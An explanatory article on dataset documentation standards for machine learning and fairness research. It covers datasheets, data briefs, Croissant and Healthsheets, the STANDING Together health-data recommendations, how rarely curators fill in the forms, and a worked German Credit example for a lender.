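A bank that can't yet test a method on its own loans can still compare its customers with the people in a published test, if it has a description of the data, including who is in it, when they borrowed and what counted as a default. Researchers have proposed several standard formats for such descriptions. Many papers cite these formats, but far fewer dataset curators fill them in.

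### What the main formats ask for

| Format | First proposed | What the curator writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 2018 | Answers to more than 50 questions on the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance |
| Data statement | 2018 | For text: the variety of language and the demographics of the speakers |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 2018 | At first, statistics on each column and on how columns vary together; in later versions, answers to 51 questions, shown with icons |
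| Data brief | 2022 | The purpose, the columns (especially protected attributes), the source of the labels, the prediction task, the subject area and the fairness problems studied with the data |
| Croissant | 2024 | The files and columns, in a form that software can read; an extension adds 20 attributes on responsible AI |

Datasheets are named after the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components, and nutrition labels after the labels on food packaging. Datasheets and data statements consist mostly of open questions, which make curators think about their choices, but the answers take a long time to write and are hard to search.

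Fabris and colleagues wrote full datasheets and nutrition labels for Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, but could not do the same for all 226 datasets in their survey. They therefore designed a shorter format, the data brief, and wrote one for each dataset. They also contacted the datasets' creators and other people who knew the data well, and 79 sent feedback.

Croissant is meant to be read by software as well as people. *CroissantMiner* (2026) reports that more than 700,000 datasets now have Croissant files, on platforms such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. Platforms probably generated many of these files automatically. A program can list a dataset's columns, but a person has to supply information about who chose the labels or which people are missing from the data.

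### Documentation debt

"Technical debt" is programmers' term for the later cost of writing software quickly instead of well. By analogy, Emily Bender and colleagues said that very large, undocumented training sets carry a documentation debt, because nobody can go back and document them. *Tackling Documentation Debt* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to all the datasets that a research field uses. It divides the debt into opacity, when a dataset is poorly documented, and sparsity, when good information exists but doesn't reach the people who need it.

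Opacity and sparsity need different remedies. The COMPAS data are opaque because they don't clearly show whether each defendant was free before trial, and somebody would have to go back to the jail records to fix that. German Credit was opaque as long as its only documentation gave the wrong codes for sex. Since the correction in 2019, the problem has been sparsity, and a longer datasheet would not help because the researchers who still use the column haven't seen the correction.

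### A filled-in example

Suppose a paper reports that a model trained on German Credit has similar error rates for younger and older borrowers. A lender wants to know whether the same would be true of its own customers. Five entries would give it most of what it needs to know about the data:

| Entry | German Credit | What the lender can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People who received loans from a regional bank in southern Germany | The result may not hold for a lender with a different kind of customer |
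| Period | 1973 to 1975 | Jobs, incomes and lending practices have changed in fifty years |
| Label source | Whether the borrower paid every instalment on time | A lender that counts only payments 90 days late as defaults is predicting something else |
| Group definitions | Age in years; sex and marital status share one column | The lender can ask for results in its own age bands, but should ignore any result for sex |
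| Exclusions | No refused applicants, and far too many bad loans | Error rates might carry over, but the share of warnings that prove right will not |

The lender would probably decide that the paper is a poor guide to its own customers. These entries are much more useful for ruling a result out than for confirming it. Even a lender in the same region with similar customers would need its own data to check that the error rates were the same.

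The standard forms don't reliably cover all five. In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the questions in five formats and found that only the Healthsheet, a version of the datasheet for medical data, has specific questions about the data's countries of origin and the criteria for including people. A careful curator would probably mention both in an ordinary datasheet, but it has no specific question about either.

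### What papers leave out

The lender would also need to know what the researchers did with the data, such as the age they used to separate younger from older borrowers. Simson and colleagues looked for such details on 262 prediction experiments in the papers, their appendices and any source code. They graded each experiment on whether a reader could tell what the model predicted, which features it used and which attributes the researchers treated as protected.

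The features were the least clear. In 98 experiments, the researchers gave too little information to identify them, and in another 34 a reader who knew the dataset would have had to guess, which together make up half of the experiments. In 41 experiments (16%) they gave too little information on the predicted outcome, and in 23 (9%) too little on the protected attributes. These last two gaps are rarer but more serious, because a reader can't interpret a fairness metric without knowing which outcome and which groups it describes.

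Code would have filled many of these gaps, but Simson and colleagues found it for only 108 of 280 dataset uses (39%). They didn't count code that implemented a new method without reproducing the paper's experiments, so the share with any published code was higher. The papers date from 2021 or earlier, and reporting may have improved since.

Dataset names are a poor substitute for these details. In the Bank Marketing experiment, different versions of the same data gave almost unrelated fairness rankings. Clear reporting lets readers notice a bad choice, even though it can't correct it. Ten papers stated that they took sex from German Credit, so readers who know about the coding error can disregard those results. If the papers had reported only "a protected attribute", the results would have looked more reliable than they were.

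Simson and colleagues recommend that authors state the version of the dataset, the outcome, the features, the protected attributes and every processing step, in an appendix if space is short. They also want authors to publish their preprocessing code even when they share the cleaned data, since it is hard to reconstruct the processing from the cleaned file. Doing both should take much less work than documenting a dataset, because the authors already have the code and know what they did.

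### Recommendations for health data

Medicine has some of the most detailed guidance on documentation. In December 2024, the international project STANDING Together published 29 recommendations for datasets used to develop, test or monitor medical AI. According to *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024), more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. The project used the Delphi method, in which participants vote on proposals over several rounds and the organizers revise the wording between rounds. In the first online round, 194 people voted, and 106 voted in the second. A group of 26 people then met to settle the final list.

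The online rounds removed no items, because dropping one required at least 75% of voters to want it excluded. The meeting was stricter, requiring 70% of votes in favour to keep an item, and it removed three. The process shows what a broad group of experts, patients and regulators could agree on, but it didn't test whether medical AI becomes fairer when people follow the recommendations.

Eighteen of the recommendations are for curators, who should provide a plain-language summary and describe the data's origin, the sampling method and any changes over time, such as new equipment. They should also list the groups in the dataset and any known to be missing. For attributes such as ethnicity, they should explain who recorded them, whether anyone merged categories, and how many people are classed as "unknown" or "other".

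Curators should also point out measurements and labels that may be biased. Alderman and colleagues cite pulse oximeters, which overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. Another example is the use of healthcare costs as a proxy for healthcare needs, the flaw that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the care-management algorithm. With a note on that label, a buyer would have known to compare the algorithm's scores with patients' health as well as their costs.

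The other 11 recommendations are for people who use the data to build or test a product. Before testing, they should identify the groups that the product could fail or harm. They should then report its performance for each group, with a margin of error, and look for performance gaps in groups they hadn't identified beforehand. They should also explain how the dataset's purpose differs from the product's intended use, and how they will monitor and reduce any risk to patients. Developers who use a fairness intervention should report the method, the metric and any difference in thresholds. The recommendations don't endorse such interventions, because researchers still disagree about their validity.

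Nobody has to meet every item, but those who leave one out should explain why. If individual records of an attribute could put people in danger, curators can publish totals instead, as Sony did for disability in its FHIBE photo dataset.

STANDING Together does not prescribe a documentation format, but suggests that curators consider datasheets or Healthsheets. To test whether existing formats would be enough, Heinke and colleagues broke the recommendations for curators into 51 pieces of information and compared them with the questions in five formats, broken down the same way. The Healthsheet covers 29 of the 51, and Google's Data Card covers 16. Thirteen are missing from all five formats, including the curators' competing interests, what they did to reduce bias, and any bias that labelling may have introduced.

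The documentation formats differ a great deal. Of the 138 pieces of information requested across them, 76 appear in only one format. The exact counts depend on judgement, since six people had to decide which questions were equivalent.

### How often curators fill in the forms

Heinke and colleagues also looked for completed forms in academic articles, on the code-sharing site GitHub and elsewhere, mostly in 2024. They found about 260, including 176 datasheets, 55 Data Cards, 24 nutrition labels and two Healthsheets. Only 18 described health datasets. They analysed 1,332 articles that cite the main paper on datasheets, and just 64 contained or mentioned a completed datasheet.

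That rate, just under 5%, understates uptake because many articles that cite the paper introduce no dataset to document. The search could also have missed documents that companies don't publish. Two of the newer fairness datasets, Sony's photographs and the census data of Ding and colleagues, have datasheets.

The largest source of evidence is Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, which gives curators a template for a "dataset card" with five main sections. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 31% had a card with any text, but those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had something in every section, compared with 7.9% of datasets with cards but no downloads.

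Most users download datasets that have some documentation. But the section on social impact, bias and other limitations makes up only 2.1% of the text in the top 100 dataset cards, so even a card with text in every section can contain little that is useful to a fairness researcher.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 cards more closely. None left out a main section, but 10 of the 19 subsections were empty in at least 57% of the cards. Only 18% of the cards documented the source of the data, which is one of the first things the lender in the example would want to know. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) also finds that cards tend to be less complete when the labels are crowdsourced (a correlation of −0.38), which is when readers have particular reason to ask who the labellers were.

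All these studies measure whether documentation is present without checking whether it is accurate. The original documentation of German Credit would have scored well on completeness because it listed a meaning for every code, even though some of those meanings were wrong.

### Whether documentation changes what people do

The link between documentation and downloads on Hugging Face is only a correlation. Good dataset cards may attract users, but owners of popular datasets may also have more time to write cards and more users asking questions. Yang, Liang and Zou looked at the site at one point in time, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

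Users report that they value documentation. Heinke and colleagues surveyed 29 people who create health datasets or use them to build AI. The users rated particular documentation formats useful or very useful in 37 of 45 evaluations. The researchers recruited partly through specialist conferences, so the sample probably has a higher proportion of enthusiasts than the field. The ratings also measure only how useful the formats seemed to respondents, who may approve of datasheets without reading them.

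There is some evidence that documentation can improve understanding. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which interactive documentation helped people understand how a model behaved. That study was about models, not datasets. Also, a researcher who understands a dataset's faults may still use it because reviewers expect it.

None of these studies tests whether documentation changes which data people choose or how they analyse it. A simple test would be to ask researchers to plan a fairness analysis of German Credit, giving half of them the original description and half the corrected one, and compare the share in each group who choose sex as the protected attribute. If 45% did so with the original, as in the papers that Simson and colleagues examined, about 65 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half.

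Until someone runs an experiment like that, the papers that kept using the sex attribute after the German Credit correction are the nearest thing to a test. They show that publishing a correction isn't enough, but not whether people ignore warnings they have seen, because the old version remained available and its users may never have seen the new one.

### Cost, box-ticking and unread corrections

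Good documentation can take a lot of time and money. Heinke and colleagues needed more than 15 people over two months to prepare a Healthsheet for a diabetes dataset, and they know of no career or funding rewards for such work. Alderman and colleagues accept that small teams may struggle to find the time and money, and want funders to pay for it. Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, warn that following all the STANDING Together recommendations could be a significant expense for health systems already short of money.

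The argument for documenting a dataset thoroughly is that curators do the work once and every user benefits. Without documentation, outsiders have to reconstruct the facts, as Ding and colleagues did for Adult. Some facts are lost for good once the people who know them have moved on. A dataset with few users may not justify two months of work, but even a data brief could cover the five entries in the lender's example.

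Software can reduce the work of documenting datasets by drafting the documentation from existing papers and web pages, as *CroissantMiner* and *AdaQE-CG* aim to do. This could help with sparsity, since it gathers scattered information in one place, but it can do much less about opacity. If a hospital never wrote down why some patients are missing from its records, a program has nothing to extract, and it would be better to leave the field blank than to fill it with a plausible guess.

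A second objection is that mandatory forms encourage people to tick boxes. The Hugging Face cards that have every main section but mostly empty subsections suggest this worry is justified. Alderman and colleagues hope for "culture change rather than checklists", and ask curators to write a reflective answer to each item instead of yes or no. They also want readers to treat an admitted limitation as a strength. But a reflective answer is harder to check than a tick, and a curator whose funding depends on the dataset's success has a reason to play down its faults, so someone independent would have to read the answers.

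Requiring documentation at least gets it written. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, now requires Croissant files for dataset submissions. However, *CroissantMiner* describes a critical gap in what these files cover, and cites an analysis in which only 40% of dataset papers submitted to NeurIPS addressed ethical concerns. The requirement also doesn't apply to authors who only reuse datasets such as Adult or German Credit, and Simson and colleagues found reporting failures in papers that use datasets.

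Dataset documentation in medicine is still largely voluntary. Laws and Cockburn report that medical regulators in Britain and Australia and a British research funder have acknowledged the STANDING Together recommendations, which Laws helped develop. That falls far short of refusing to approve a product whose developer hasn't followed them. Laws and Cockburn also note a lack of templates and other tools for putting the recommendations into practice.

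A more general standard may be on the way. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) uses a preliminary draft from September 2025 that includes a template for documenting datasets. A common template would make descriptions easier to compare, but it would not help researchers who don't read them.

The best way to get corrections read is probably to put them where users can't miss them. The owner of a repository could replace a faulty file, or at least show a warning before the download. Software packages could remove German Credit's false sex column and show an error explaining why to any researcher who asked for it. Reviewers could also ask authors to state the population, period, label source, group definitions and exclusions for every dataset they use. This would take a paragraph per dataset, and an author who had to define the groups in German Credit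 would have a reason to look up the codes.
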